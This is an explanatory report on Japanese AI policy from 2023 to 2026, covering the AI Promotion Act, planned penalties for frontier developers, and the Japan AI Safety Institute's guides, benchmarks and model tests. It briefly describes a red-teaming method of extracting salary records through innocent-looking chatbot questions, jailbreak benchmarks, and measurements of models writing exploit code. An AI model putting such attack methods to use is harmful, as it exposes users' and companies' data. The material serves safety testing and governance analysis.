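# Japan's AI Safety Institute and AI Promotion Act: safety and promotion in Japanese AI policy

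## Why did Japan set out to promote AI and make it safe at the same time?

Japan's policy on artificial intelligence rests on two recent steps. In February 2024 the government opened the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI), a small public body that studies how to test AI systems for safety. In May 2025 the Diet, the national parliament, passed the Act on Promotion of Research and Development and Utilization of AI-Related Technologies, or AI Promotion Act, whose main purpose is to get more AI built and used in Japan and which carries no penalties. (Government texts shorten the name to "AI Act", which is also the usual name of the European Union's far stricter law.)

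Ministers have presented caution and promotion as a single policy from the beginning. In May 2023, Prime Minister Fumio Kishida told the first meeting of the AI Strategy Council, a new panel of experts, that AI could benefit the economy and society but that "it also has risks, so it's important to deal with both appropriately" (The Japan Times, 2023).

Much of the later argument depends on which risks he and his successors meant. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Frontier risk is the severe harm that those models could cause or enable, such as large cyberattacks or loss of human control over the models. Much weaker systems can cause more ordinary harms, such as leaked company data, copied artwork and fraud with cloned voices. Soft law consists of guidelines and principles that a state publishes but cannot enforce with penalties, whereas hard law is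 binding.

### Hiroshima, Bletchley Park and a Japanese institute

Japan chaired the G7 group of large democracies in 2023, and at the Hiroshima summit that May, Kishida proposed a joint effort on rules for advanced AI, which became the Hiroshima AI Process. By the end of October it had produced guiding principles and a code of conduct for developers, and on 1 December the G7's digital ministers endorsed the full package. Habuka and Socol de la Osa, in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, call it the first of its kind that the group's leaders had agreed to.

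Under the first of the eleven actions in the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, developers should test their systems at several points before release, using both their own staff and independent outsiders. One method is red teaming, or deliberately trying to make a system behave badly. The tests should check whether a model makes chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons easier to obtain, can find and exploit software flaws, could interfere with critical infrastructure, or can copy itself or train other models.

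After release, developers should watch for misuse, publish a report on the abilities and limits of each significant new model, and share information about incidents with one another and with governments. They should also protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) from theft. The remaining actions concern risk-management policies, labels for AI-generated content, safety research, work on problems such as climate and health, technical standards, and the protection of personal data and copyright.

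The G7 governments offered the code as voluntary guidance for companies to follow "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches", and left each country free to choose its own approach. They thus postponed the question of binding rules, and Japan, which had led the work on the code, still had to decide whether to adopt them at home.

The institute came out of the same few weeks of diplomacy. Kishida took part online in the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 2 November 2023, and pointed to the Hiroshima work](The Japan Times 2023).

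The Japan Times reported that he was referring to the G7's joint statement of 30 October. Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes around the time of the summit, and Japan announced its own the following month.

Kishida announced Japan's AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) at the AI Strategy Council meeting on 21 December 2023, according to the Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *AI Strategy Council* (2023). He explained that "international awareness of AI safety has been growing" and that Japan needed a body to research evaluation methods and create standards, as quoted in Digital Watch's *Japan to Establish AI Safety Institute in January 2024*. J-AISI opened on 14 February 2024, slightly later than the planned January date. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry listed work with the American and British institutes among J-AISI's main tasks.

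Ichikawa (2025), in *Norms in New Technological Domains*, thinks the motive was mainly diplomatic. He is a professor at Hitotsubashi University and wrote the paper for a Washington think tank with support from the Japanese government. He argues that Japan cares more about making AI rules compatible across borders than about reducing AI risks at home, because it lacks the market power to set standards, as the United States can, and cannot export its regulation, as the European Union does. The events of late 2023 fit his reading fairly well, since Japan's institute followed so soon after the British and American ones.

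### How far behind Japan was

Japan's reasons for promoting AI were domestic. The Cabinet Office's one-page case for the law, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案（AI法案）概要*, begins by stating that Japan lags in developing and using AI. The table gives the share of people who have ever used generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) and the share of companies that use it in at least one area of work. The figures come from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *個人におけるAI利用* (2026) and its companion chapter on business, *企業等におけるAI利用の進展* (2026). The exception is company use in 2023, which comes from the Cabinet Office and is given in whole numbers. Years are Japanese fiscal years.

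| | People, 2023 | People, 2024 | People, 2025 | Companies, 2023 | Companies, 2024 | Companies, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9.1% | 26.7% | 58.8% | 47% | 55.2% | 86.4% |
| United States | 46.3% | 68.8% | 75.6% | 85% | 90.6% | 90.9% |
| Germany | 34.6% | 59.2% | 75.6% | 73% | 90.3% | 91.6% |
| China | 56.3% | 81.2% | 93.6% | 84% | 95.8% | 98.1% |

The gap in private AI investment is wider. In 2023 Japan ranked twelfth in the world with about $0.7 billion, against $67.2 billion in the United States. *AISIへの期待* (齊藤, 2026), a set of Cabinet Office slides, gives 2024 figures of $0.93 billion for Japan, $9.29 billion for China and $109.08 billion for the United States. American investment thus grew from about 96 times Japan's to about 117 times.

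Whether Japan is still falling behind depends on the measure. The Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (14 July 2026) states that the gaps in use and private investment "had in fact widened by 2025". The 2024 figures suggest this is true of investment, but the newest survey suggests that the gap in use has narrowed. The gap in individual use between Japan and the United States grew from 37 percentage points in 2023 to 42 in 2024, then shrank to 17 in 2025.

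Part of that drop comes from a change in the survey, which in 2025 added teenagers aged 15 to 19, who use AI heavily in Japan. Among people aged 20 and over, the Japanese figure is 52.2% and the survey's age groups imply about 74% for Americans, so the gap is still only about 22 points. The most likely explanation for the plan's wording is that the ministry had not yet released the new figures. MLex's *Japan's AI adoption improves, but remains behind peers* (2026) gives the release date as 24 July, ten days after the date on the plan.

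Japan has not caught up as much as it seems, though. About three in ten Japanese users use generative AI almost every day, compared with more than four in ten in each of the other countries. Among Japanese companies, 27% report no organised effort to change their work with it, compared with less than 5% elsewhere. The company survey also covered only firms that had already begun to digitise, so 86.4% is probably too high for Japanese business as a whole.

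Alongside figures on the lag, the Cabinet Office cited a 2023 survey by the accounting firm KPMG in which 77% of Japanese respondents thought AI needed regulation, a higher share than in the United States, Germany or China. Only 13% thought existing rules were enough to use it safely. If people hold back from using AI because it worries them, making it safer also promotes its use. The AI Strategy Team's *「AI制度に関する考え方」について* (2024), a government paper on whether AI needed legislation, described guardrails as necessary for innovation and therefore not opposed to it.

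The evidence for that link is mixed. In the ministry's 2025 survey, 42.4% of Japanese who do not use text-generating AI said they had no need of it, and 38.8% said they did not know how to use it. Only 10.4% named leaks, security or safety, about half the American share. Training and useful products may therefore do more to increase individual use than any safety rule. The evidence is stronger for companies. According to 齊藤's slides, Japanese firms are more anxious about the risks than American and German ones, and also less convinced of the benefits.

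### From guidelines to a draft with penalties, and back

Before 2024, Japan relied almost entirely on soft law. The economy ministry established this approach in January 2022 with non-binding guidelines for companies. Ichikawa counted sentences in national AI strategies and found that 2.5% of those in Japan's 2022 text concerned governance, compared with 24% in the British strategy and 65% in the European Commission's white paper.

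The AI Strategy Team gave practical reasons for the approach. Japan is ageing and wants AI to make up for its shortage of workers, legislation moves more slowly than the technology, and detailed duties might block innovation. Ichikawa adds that Japanese companies tend to follow official guidance voluntarily, though he concedes that guidelines often fail to reach small firms and that malicious actors ignore them.

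His main explanation is cultural. He argues that Japanese people do not share the Western fear that a future AI could threaten humanity's survival, partly because of Shinto and Buddhist ideas of continuity between people and things, and partly because Japanese popular fiction shows robots as friends. This is hard to test. It is consistent with 77% wanting regulation if they fear fakes and fraud, and deepfakes top the list of worries in the ministry's survey. But none of the eleven risks on that list concerns loss of control, so the survey doesn't show whether people fear it.

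Pressure for binding rules came from inside the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP). Its AI project team, led by the lawmaker Masaaki Taira, planned to propose a law by the end of 2024 with penalties for large-model developers such as OpenAI, according to Reuters' *Japan's ruling party pushes for AI legislation within 2024, Nikkei reports*. In February, four lawyers and a professor working with the team published a draft, which *Publishing of a working draft* (Ochiai and Hirayama, 2024) describes as aimed specifically at frontier models.

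The draft in *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案*, by 殿村, 岡田 and colleagues (2024), would have had the state designate developers whose models exceed a certain scale or serve certain purposes. It gives those developers seven duties, including red teaming in high-risk areas and protecting unreleased weights. The duties closely follow the voluntary commitments that American companies made to the White House in 2023. Industry writes the detailed standards. Developers report regularly to the state or to a body such as J-AISI, and the state can demand corrections, inspect premises after an incident, and impose fines or criminal penalties. The draft does not set the size of the fines.

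Their argument rested on two scenarios in which Japan alone has no such law. In the first, a company from a country outside the Hiroshima AI Process offers a frontier model in Japan, and the Japanese government cannot assess the risk because it knows nothing about the model's training data or security. In the second, an American model causes trouble worldwide at the same time. Its developer responds first to the American and European authorities, which can compel it to answer, and Japan gets information later and in less detail while the damage spreads.

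Ichikawa thinks the LDP acted because it feared criticism for inadequate legislation if advanced AI caused trouble around the world. That seems too narrow an explanation of the drafters' motives, at least, since both of their scenarios concern harm inside Japan and the government's inability to foresee it.

In May 2024 the government's AI Strategy Team considered whether to regulate large or high-risk AI by law, but didn't settle the question. It acknowledged that Japan had no binding law for such systems. Supporters of regulation held that voluntary measures might not reduce risk enough and that rules would reassure users. Opponents pointed to compliance costs, a chilling effect on business, and the difficulty of enforcing rules against foreign developers that chose to ignore them. The team suggested a compromise in which a statute would set the basic duties and J-AISI would work out the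 details with industry. Its paper lists experts' warnings that AI could escape human control under "other", the last of its six categories of risk, alongside job losses.

A study group on legislation began work that August. It met seven times and heard from 15 researchers, businesses and others, according to the AI Strategic Council's interim report (*中間とりまとめ*). The draft of 26 December no longer included the duties and penalties for frontier developers. According to The Japan Times (2024), the panel instead asked for a national strategy, a stronger command function in government, and a law to help the state get developers to cooperate after a serious problem. Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba, Kishida's successor, told his government to submit a bill to the Diet promptly.

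The reasons on record are public unease and AI development and use that trailed other countries, as the figures above show. The AI Strategic Council's *Overviews of Interim Report* also calls for continued review of the legal system as risks develop, so the panel did not rule out stricter law later. Taira himself, by then digital minister, backed the new course. According to minutes published by the Cabinet Office, he told the council that Japan aimed to minimise risk, maximise benefit and become the most AI-friendly country in the world.

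The panel adopted its draft weeks before Donald Trump took office in January 2025, which suggests that domestic worries about falling behind had already driven much of the shift to a softer course. Trump's return surely made that course easier to defend. That month he revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI, which had been one of the foreign models for the LDP draft. The new approach kept the LDP drafters' concern about information but dropped their means of compelling its disclosure.

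### Timeline, 2023 to 2026

- May 2023: The AI Strategy Council holds its first meeting, and Japan launches the Hiroshima AI Process.
- 30 October 2023: G7 leaders welcome the Hiroshima principles and code of conduct.
- 2 November 2023: Kishida joins the UK AI Safety Summit online.
- 21 December 2023: Kishida announces a Japanese AI safety institute.
- 14 February 2024: J-AISI opens.
- February 2024: Lawyers working with the LDP publish a draft law on frontier models.
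- April 2024: Two ministries issue the AI Guidelines for Business.
- 2 August 2024: The study group on AI legislation meets for the first time.
- 26 December 2024: The AI Strategy Council adopts the draft interim report.
- February 2025: The council publishes the final interim report, and the cabinet sends the bill to the Diet.
- 28 May 2025: The Diet passes the AI Promotion Act.
- September 2025: The act takes full effect.
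- 19 December 2025: The prime minister orders an expansion of J-AISI.
- 23 December 2025: The cabinet adopts the first AI Basic Plan.
- May 2026: The LDP issues the English edition of its *AI White Paper 2.0*.
- 14 July 2026: The government issues the second AI Basic Plan.
- 24 July 2026: The communications ministry releases its new figures on AI use.

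## What does the AI Promotion Act require, and what can the government do under it?

The AI Promotion Act has 28 articles and a few supplementary provisions, nearly all of which set tasks for public bodies, according to the official English text, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025). One Asia Lawyers Group (2026), a law firm, counts only one article that in substance addresses companies in its newsletter for businesses, *日本のAI法制*.

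The Diet passed the act on 28 May 2025. Most of it took effect on 4 June, the day it was promulgated. The chapters on the AI Basic Plan (the cabinet's AI strategy) and the AI Strategic Headquarters (the body of ministers that directs AI policy) took effect on 1 September.

### Duties and powers in the text

The Act's purpose, under Article 1, is to improve people's lives and develop the economy by promoting AI research and use. Under the principles in Article 3, AI policy should fit Japan's existing laws on science and digital society and cover every stage from basic research to daily use. It should also maintain Japan's ability to develop its own AI, make its AI industry more competitive, and give the country a leading role in international cooperation.

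The fourth paragraph of Article 3 covers risk. It requires the state to ensure transparency and take "other necessary measures" because AI developed or used for wrong purposes, or in inappropriate ways, could help criminals, leak personal information or infringe copyright. The paragraph does not mention frontier risk, but its reference to other harms to people's daily lives is broad enough to include it.

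Article 7 applies to anyone who develops or provides products or services that use AI, or who uses AI in business, and it makes no exception for foreign firms. These businesses should "endeavor" to use AI to become more efficient and create new industries, and they "must cooperate" with the measures that national and local governments take under the act.

Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* describes this second duty as an obligation to make reasonable efforts, but the official translation uses that softer wording only for research institutes and citizens. Businesses are therefore legally required to cooperate. There is no penalty for failing to do so, so the distinction matters mainly when officials want to press a reluctant company.

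Under Article 13, the government must issue guidelines that follow international norms. Under Article 16, it must collect information on AI trends, analyse cases in which AI has infringed people's rights, and use its findings to give guidance, advice or information to companies and others. Other articles commit it to supporting research, shared computing facilities and datasets, training and education.

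Article 18 requires the AI Basic Plan, which the headquarters drafts and the prime minister takes to the cabinet for a decision. Under Articles 19 to 24, the prime minister chairs the headquarters, the chief cabinet secretary and the minister for AI strategy are deputies, and every other minister is a member. Article 25 lets the headquarters request documents and explanations from ministries, local governments and public corporations. If it finds a particular need, it may also ask anyone else for help, which would include a private AI developer.

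A supplementary provision requires the government to review how the act is working and to take any measures it finds necessary, but sets no deadline.

### When an AI service harms people

Suppose an AI service lets anyone turn a photograph of a stranger into a sexual image, and people in Japan complain. Officials would begin with Article 16. They could ask the company how the feature works, what filters it has and how many people have used it, and remind the company of its duty to cooperate, but they could not enter its offices or seize its records.

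Article 16 is better suited to harm that has already happened than to harm that might happen. When a government working group began reviewing the act in October 2026, one member noted that the analysis of cases presupposes an infringement, and asked whether the state could demand reports when an infringement was only likely. This account comes from 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026), a news report based on the group's papers.

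After studying the case, the government could advise the company to block such images or give it more pointed guidance. If the company declined, the act would not let officials order a change, suspend the service or impose a fine.

Future of Privacy Forum cites Japanese press reports that the government could probably name offenders in serious cases, and argues that the damage to their reputations would deter companies. The act has no clause on naming companies, so the authority would have to come from the general wording at the end of Article 16, which lets the government "take other necessary measures". But a minister can criticise a company at a press conference without any special power.

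Punishment has to come from other laws. The Cabinet Office describes the act as an addition to the Penal Code and industry-specific laws. A user who posts the image could be prosecuted for defamation or obscenity under the Penal Code. The Copyright Act and the Act on the Protection of Personal Information also carry penalties, and the victim can sue for damages.

These laws work better against the person who made or spread the image than against the company whose model produced it. A member of the working group observed that industry laws apply close to the point of use and leave model development and testing unregulated.

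### The Grok case

In January 2026, users of X, Elon Musk's social network, were using its AI tool Grok to undress real people in photographs. On 16 January Kimi Onoda, the minister for AI strategy, said that the Cabinet Office had asked X for immediate improvements but had received no response. She promised to examine "all possible options, including legal measures", according to Reuters' *Japan probing Musk's Grok AI service over inappropriate images* (2026).

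Bernama (2026), citing Kyodo News, reported that the government also asked X for its plan to deal with the images and might issue guidance under the AI Promotion Act if nothing improved. Officials had therefore not yet issued even formal guidance. *Japan rebukes X over Grok sexual deepfake images, promises action* (Kwaak, 2026) called this response Japan's sternest warning yet.

X had already changed the tool. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) dates the announcement to 14 January, two days before Onoda spoke. The company said it had stopped all users from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. Criticism had come from many countries by then, so the change is poor evidence that Japan's request worked.

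The working group's outline of 18 November 2026 provides better evidence on Article 16. According to a second report by 日本時事新聞, the government had used the article to investigate, and some companies had not cooperated. The outline identifies neither the companies nor the investigations, so X may or may not be among them. The duty in Article 7 was not enough to make every company cooperate. The refusals are weaker evidence about the threat of bad publicity, because the government seems not to have published the companies' names.

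### The December 2025 guidelines

On 19 December 2025, the AI Strategic Headquarters used Article 13 to adopt guidelines on the appropriate development and use of AI. The government has since aligned more detailed guidance with them. Companies can also use the 2024 AI Guidelines for Business, which reached version 1.2 in March 2026.

Neither document is binding, but One Asia Lawyers Group warns companies not to assume that they need do nothing, because the guidelines cover what the act leaves open and set the standard of conduct in practice. This advice is sensible for a Japanese company that deals with ministries and large customers, but a developer abroad with few ties to Japan has less reason to follow it.

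The government has kept adding to this soft law. *Japan adopts new guidelines urging AI companies to disclose training data* (Amber V, 2026) describes a later code meant to combat intellectual property infringement. The Japanese public was sceptical of the code because it is not binding.

### Two AI Basic Plans in seven months

The cabinet adopted the first AI Basic Plan on 23 December 2025 and the second on 14 July 2026. The government intends to revise the plan about once a year, but brought the second forward because of agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and carry out tasks by themselves. According to *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*, a Jiji Press story carried by Japan Herald, the drafters also considered advanced models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos and the cyberattacks these might enable.

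The first plan presented AI as an answer to a shrinking population, weak domestic investment and stagnant wages, and the government as an early user. The Digital Agency's *ガバメントAI（源内）の取組* (2026) records that Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi ordered in December 2025 that more than 100,000 officials be given access to GENAI, the government's own AI service, from May 2026. The Cabinet Office's text of the second plan gives the number of officials as 180,000.

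The second plan sets more ambitious goals for industry. It favours "vertical AI", built for a single field such as shipbuilding or medical care, and "physical AI", which controls robots and other machines. It also calls for Japan to avoid depending too much on any one country or company for AI. Its broadest target, which has no deadline, is for almost all citizens to use AI routinely.

The plan contains no budget. A footnote projects combined public and private investment by fiscal year 2040 of 23.1, 10.5 and 68.0 trillion yen, in areas that include vertical AI, AI robots and semiconductors (the provisional English translation is unclear about how the sums are divided). It is hard to tell from these sums how much the state will spend, since they include private money. The footnote also projects that faster adoption of AI will add 0.2 percentage points to productivity growth.

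The second plan lists more risks than the first. It describes new disputes over people's likenesses, voices and copyrights, and concerns about emotional dependence on AI, unclear responsibility and lost jobs. It also adds terrorism with chemical, biological or nuclear materials, and AI agents that find and attack weaknesses in computer systems without human help. The closest it comes to mentioning loss of human control is a reference to large failures caused by chains of malfunctions.

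The adopted plan contains no penalties for "high-risk" AI, although press reports in June 2026 had mentioned them. In the plan's governance section, the government commits to using Article 16 in a "more agile" way and to continuously reviewing its AI rules, including the AI Promotion Act. The headquarters will gather information on incidents and prompt ministries to check their own rules. The government will also improve advice services for citizens harmed by AI and use frontier AI to search important government systems for weaknesses. It also promises to enlarge J-AISI.

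The only new penalty in the plan concerns personal data. A 2026 amendment to the data protection law makes AI development easier by letting organisations share personal data without consent if the recipients use it only for AI development and similar work that counts as producing statistics. Those who break these conditions will face penalties.

### The return of penalties

The working group for the review promised in the plan first met on 28 October 2026 under Joji Shishido, a professor at the University of Tokyo. Its seven members include the lawyers Keiji Tonomura (殿村) and Atsushi Okada (岡田), who helped write the LDP team's 2024 draft law on frontier models. At that meeting, one member said that voluntary information-gathering under Article 16 worked in some cases but not in others. Another view was that some disclosure might now need to be required by binding law.

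On 11 November officials proposed narrow regulation. They divided AI by ability and risks by type, and judged that the need for binding rules was strong only where highly capable AI posed specified risks. Existing laws and guidelines would cover everything else.

The more detailed outline of 18 November covers misuse of AI for cyberattacks or for terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive materials, and unexpected behaviour by AI that causes serious disruption. Providers of highly capable AI would have to take safety measures and report serious harm. The government could demand further information, recommend changes and then order them. The law would apply to foreign services once their use in Japan reached a certain level. A company that only builds another firm's model into its product would probably not have to meet all of these duties.

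A company that neglected safety would break the law, but would face punishment only if it then refused the state's demands for information or action. According to the outline, regulating AI development and use as such is inappropriate, and the basic policy of promotion does not need to change.

The group also heard from six AI companies, and they disagreed. Anthropic's Japanese arm called voluntary efforts insufficient and supported binding rules for frontier developers, including requirements to report serious incidents. Google asked the government not to impose duties that apply before a product's release, and to limit incident reports to cases of serious actual damage in Japan. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, worried that rules that did not cover foreign services would burden only domestic firms.

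The government's AI strategy panel then set out the main points of a bill on 27 November. *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (Jiji Press, 2026) reported that the bill would require providers of advanced AI to take measures against cyberattacks, a requirement apparently aimed at OpenAI and Anthropic. *日本拟修改人工智能法* (IT之家, 2026), relaying Kyodo News, adds that the bill is also meant to address AI that departs from its developers' intentions. The bill would therefore make loss of control, which the 2025 act does not mention, a reason for binding rules.

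The act still has no penalties, because the government has yet to finish the bill and submit it to the Diet. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) reports maximum punishments of 100 million yen (about $628,000) for companies and a year in prison for individuals, along with inspections of company premises. The 18 November outline had left the punishments open, and these figures could change before a bill reaches the Diet.

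It is also unsettled how capable a model must be before the duties apply. The European Union and California set thresholds for training computation, at 10^25 and 10^26 operations respectively. One view in the working group was that equally capable models will need less computation in future, so Japan should test abilities as well.

The proposal brings back much of what the government dropped in 2024, including duties for frontier developers and orders backed by penalties. It is also consistent with the reasoning at the time. According to Jiji Press's *AI事業者協力へ法整備* (2024), the expert panel whose report led to the act wanted regulation only where the state could not expect companies to act voluntarily. Once some companies had refused to answer questions under Article 16, the government could argue that this condition had been met.

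For comparison, the European Union bans some uses of AI and places detailed duties on high-risk systems and general-purpose models. Its fines reach 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover, but for developers of general-purpose models the maximum is 15 million euros or 3%. South Korea's law requires risk management and human oversight for "high-impact" AI, and it requires notices to users of generative AI. It took effect on 22 January 2026 with a one-year grace period, according to APAA (2026), and its maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $21,000. If Faisal's figures are right, Japan's top fine for a company would be about thirty times South Korea's but far below the European Union's.

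## What can the Japan AI Safety Institute do, at home and abroad?

If Japan's new duties are to depend on a model's capabilities, as some members of the working group want, someone has to measure those capabilities. J-AISI is the obvious candidate, but it is not a regulator and cannot fine a company, inspect its offices or demand access to a model. It can therefore test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees.

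### Structure, staff and money

J-AISI's secretariat is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public body under the economy ministry and the Digital Agency. Two committees guide its work, according to J-AISI's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (2026). A council of twelve ministries and agencies and five research bodies discusses government policy on AI safety, with the Cabinet Office as its secretariat. A steering committee chaired by J-AISI's director discusses the institute's own projects.

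The five research bodies are IPA, RIKEN, and the national institutes for informatics, communications technology and industrial science. Akiko Murakami directs J-AISI part-time and is also group chief data officer at the insurer Sompo Holdings.

Under this arrangement, the member bodies' different rules on handling information make it hard to react quickly, and limits on public-sector pay make it hard to hire, according to J-AISI's annual report, *AI セーフティ年次レポート 2025* (2026). Britain put its institute inside a single ministry, so that the same organisation makes both policy and technical decisions.

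In slides for a government meeting on 7 April 2026, 齊藤 compares J-AISI with Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

| | Japan | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | February 2024 | November 2023 | February 2024 |
| Staff | 31, including people shared with other bodies | More than 200 (September 2025) | About 30 (2024) |
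| Staffing target | 60, then 100, eventually 200 | 300 | 80 |
| Budget | 380 million yen (supplementary budget, fiscal 2024) | £100 million at the start, or about 20 billion yen | $10 million in 2024, or about 1.5 billion yen |

The budgets are not strictly comparable, because the Japanese figure is a single supplementary budget and the British one is a founding sum. The staffing gap is clearer, with more than six times as many staff at Britain's institute as at Japan's. The comparison with CAISI is less certain, since J-AISI's annual report puts the American staff at about 60, twice the older figure in the table. J-AISI's headcount also overstates its size, because only 20 people worked there exclusively in January 2026, according to its *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート(AISI)概要と2024-25成果* (2026).

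### Plans to enlarge the institute

On 19 December 2025 an LDP subcommittee urged the government to double J-AISI's staff to 60 as a first step. It also urged the government to have every ministry lend people to the institute and to let J-AISI pay experts more than civil servants earn. The subcommittee wanted AI developers worldwide to ask J-AISI to evaluate their frontier models before release. The same day, Prime Minister Takaichi told her ministers to aim for a staff of 200, like that of Britain's institute.

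The roadmap that 齊藤 presented in April is slower, with J-AISI reaching 60 people in fiscal 2026 and 100 by fiscal 2028, and no date for 200. Even reaching 60 looked difficult. In January J-AISI had said it would like about 25 people on loan from ministries and public agencies, but the April slides provided for 13, who were to arrive by July.

J-AISI's funding grew faster than its staff. The supplementary budget for fiscal 2025 set aside 8.8 billion yen to strengthen the institute, about 23 times the earlier 380 million. The Cabinet Office planned to transfer its share to the economy ministry on 30 January 2026, and the ministry would then pass it to IPA, according to 内閣府's *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応（AISIの機能強化、AIサミットについて）*. The money was one-off, and officials were still looking for a stable source. The LDP subcommittee wanted the Cabinet Office to share responsibility for J-AISI and help fund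 it every year, which would require a change in the law.

The economy ministry (経済産業省)'s *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026) sets out part of the plan for the new money. J-AISI is to produce a guide and a testing tool for AI agents, as well as three datasets and a program for evaluating AI. It is also to design a scheme for certifying AI systems as safe. The ministry ultimately wants this work to increase private investment in AI, in line with the government's view that safety supports innovation. J-AISI's stated purpose includes making Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI.

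By late 2026 J-AISI had carried out some of these plans. It had merged its six teams into three groups, taken over a large benchmark project and begun to publish its own tests of AI models. It is unclear whether its staff had reached 60 people. Its July 2026 overview gives no headcount, and the second AI Basic Plan, from the same month, still listed the enlargement as a future task.

### Guides, a testing tool and industry groups

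In its first two years, J-AISI mostly wrote guidance. The Cabinet Office said in the April slides that J-AISI had produced only guides for companies because it lacked the people and money to build evaluation tools or test models itself. It had not checked models for hidden backdoors or for attempts to steer users' opinions. It also did not direct the national research institutes, which knew more about AI safety.

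The *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety*, first published in September 2024, sets out ten aspects of an AI system that developers and providers should check. IPA's *AI セキュリティ短信 2026 年 8 月号* (2026) quotes the definition of AI safety from version 1.20, dated 7 July 2026. The definition covers safety and fairness, privacy, security and transparency, with the aim of reducing the risks AI use creates for society. It could include a biased hiring tool or a leak of customer data, but it does not mention loss of human control.

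The red-teaming guide came out in the same month and is meant for companies that test their own AI systems. The 2025 edition includes a full worked example (春夏冬, 2026, *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介*). The example uses a system that looks up documents and uses them to answer.

The testers look at the system first, then write risk scenarios, which describe the harm the company fears, and attack scenarios, which describe how someone might cause it. For an office chatbot, the harm might be a leak of salary records, and the attack a series of innocent-looking questions that draws them out. The testers then try the attacks to see whether the protections hold, and write a report on the results and a final report. This helps a company repair its own product, but the government cannot learn from it how dangerous one model is compared with another.

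In September 2025, J-AISI released an open-source evaluation tool built by NEC and other contractors. The tool turns the two guides into specific test items and datasets, so companies do not have to design their own tests. It can also check automatically whether a system produces harmful content. Companies can use it for free and adapt it to their products. About ten companies have since joined a task force to suggest improvements.

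J-AISI also runs working groups in which industry tries out safety evaluations on real uses of AI. The groups began in March 2025. More than 30 organisations joined the first four, which cover healthcare, robotics, data quality and conformity assessment (checking that a product meets a standard). In October 2026 J-AISI announced that it would add groups on education and geographic AI.

J-AISI's most ambitious domestic project is JAI-Trust, a set of benchmarks for the safety and security of generative AI in Japan. 関根 (2026), in *JAI-Trust 日本の生成AIの安全性とセキュリティーのベンチマーク構築プロジェクト*, argues that developers cannot credibly grade their own models, and that people will accept a benchmark's results only if it has the support of a wide community. About 60 people attended the first meeting in autumn 2025. The National Institute of Informatics paid for most of the first year, and J-AISI took over in fiscal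 2026.

The project has eight subgroups. Four cover bias, harm from conversations with AI, false information and risks specific to fields such as medicine. The others cover jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules), leaks of information, AI agents and security. JAI-Trust could provide a common measure for comparing models used in Japanese, which the guides do not provide.

### J-AISI's own tests of AI models

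J-AISI has begun doing the kind of testing that the Cabinet Office found it unable to do in April. It measured how well several models could write code that exploits software flaws, and scored them out of 16 points. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) from the Chinese company Z.ai, averaged 2.80, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 5.22. J-AISI judged that the open-weight models had limited ability.

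That judgement soon needed updating, because on 30 October 2026 J-AISI published a test of the next version, GLM-5.3. The new model was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). If J-AISI used the same 16-point scale and the comparison was with GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 scored above 5.6 and overtook Claude Opus 4.8. This would matter for policy, because a developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model after people have downloaded it.

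J-AISI has thus tested at least one model from a leading American developer. But these tests are not the pre-release evaluations that the LDP subcommittee had in mind. Z.ai had already published GLM-5.3, so J-AISI did not need permission to test it. The April roadmap treats tests of new products from J-AISI's partner companies as future work.

### Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI

J-AISI signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic on 29 October 2025, the day the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met Takaichi. They agreed to exchange information and good practice on evaluating the abilities, limits and risks of AI models, according to J-AISI's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました。* (2025). They also planned to develop evaluation tools and benchmarks. Takaichi thanked Amodei for the cooperation on safety and asked for more investment in Japan.

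The agreement soon had a practical use when Anthropic briefed J-AISI in November on a spying campaign in which a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude to carry out most of the work of its cyberattacks. OpenAI signed a similar memorandum on 29 May 2026. According to J-AISI's *米OpenAI社とMOCを締結しました。* (2026), it commits the two sides to exchange views on safety evaluation, benchmarks and cybersecurity. Neither agreement's public notice mentions access to unreleased models.

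Japanese banks did better that day. Finance Minister Satsuki Katayama told reporters that OpenAI, in coordination with the American government, would give some Japanese financial institutions access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to a transcript in Mondo Visione's *OpenAI* (2026). Jiji Press' *Japan's 3 Megabanks to Gain Access to OpenAI's New AI Model* (2026) reports that the three largest banks expected to use a new OpenAI model against cyberattacks and wanted access to Claude Mythos as well. Such access helps the banks defend themselves but does not give the government an independent assessment of the models.

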